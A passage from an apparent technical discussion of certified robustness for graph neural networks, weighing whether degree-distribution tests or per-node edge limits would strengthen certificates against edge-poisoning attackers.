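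A certified budget can be too large. In the simulated graphs discussed earlier, a budget of the target's degree plus two edges was often enough to change its true class, so a certificate for that budget can be a proof of over-robustness.

### Would a degree constraint help?

None of these certificates uses the degree distribution to limit which graphs an attacker may produce. The closest is *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (2019), which certifies trained models against attackers who can change only a limited number of edges, both in total and at each node. An attacker who respects the limit at each node could still shift the graph's degree distribution by making small changes at many nodes.

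A degree test cannot weaken a certificate, because one that holds for every graph within a budget also holds for those that pass the test. Some predictions might be provably safe against the graphs that pass but not against all graphs within the budget. But the test would add almost nothing to vote counting, which uses only the number of changed edges. The edge swap described earlier changes four links, and so up to four votes, while $\Lambda$ stays at zero.

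A certificate that calculates the effect of each changed edge could gain more from the degree test. For small changes, the test mainly limits how much the sum of log-degrees can shift. A solver could represent that sum with on/off variables for each node's possible degrees. No published method does this for poisoned edges. Such a certificate's guarantee would no longer hold if the attacker ignored the test.

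A limit on changes at each node would be more useful, because it rules out graphs in which the attacker has replaced all of a target's neighbours. The target's true class is most likely to have changed in those graphs, so a guarantee that the prediction stays the same on them is of doubtful value.
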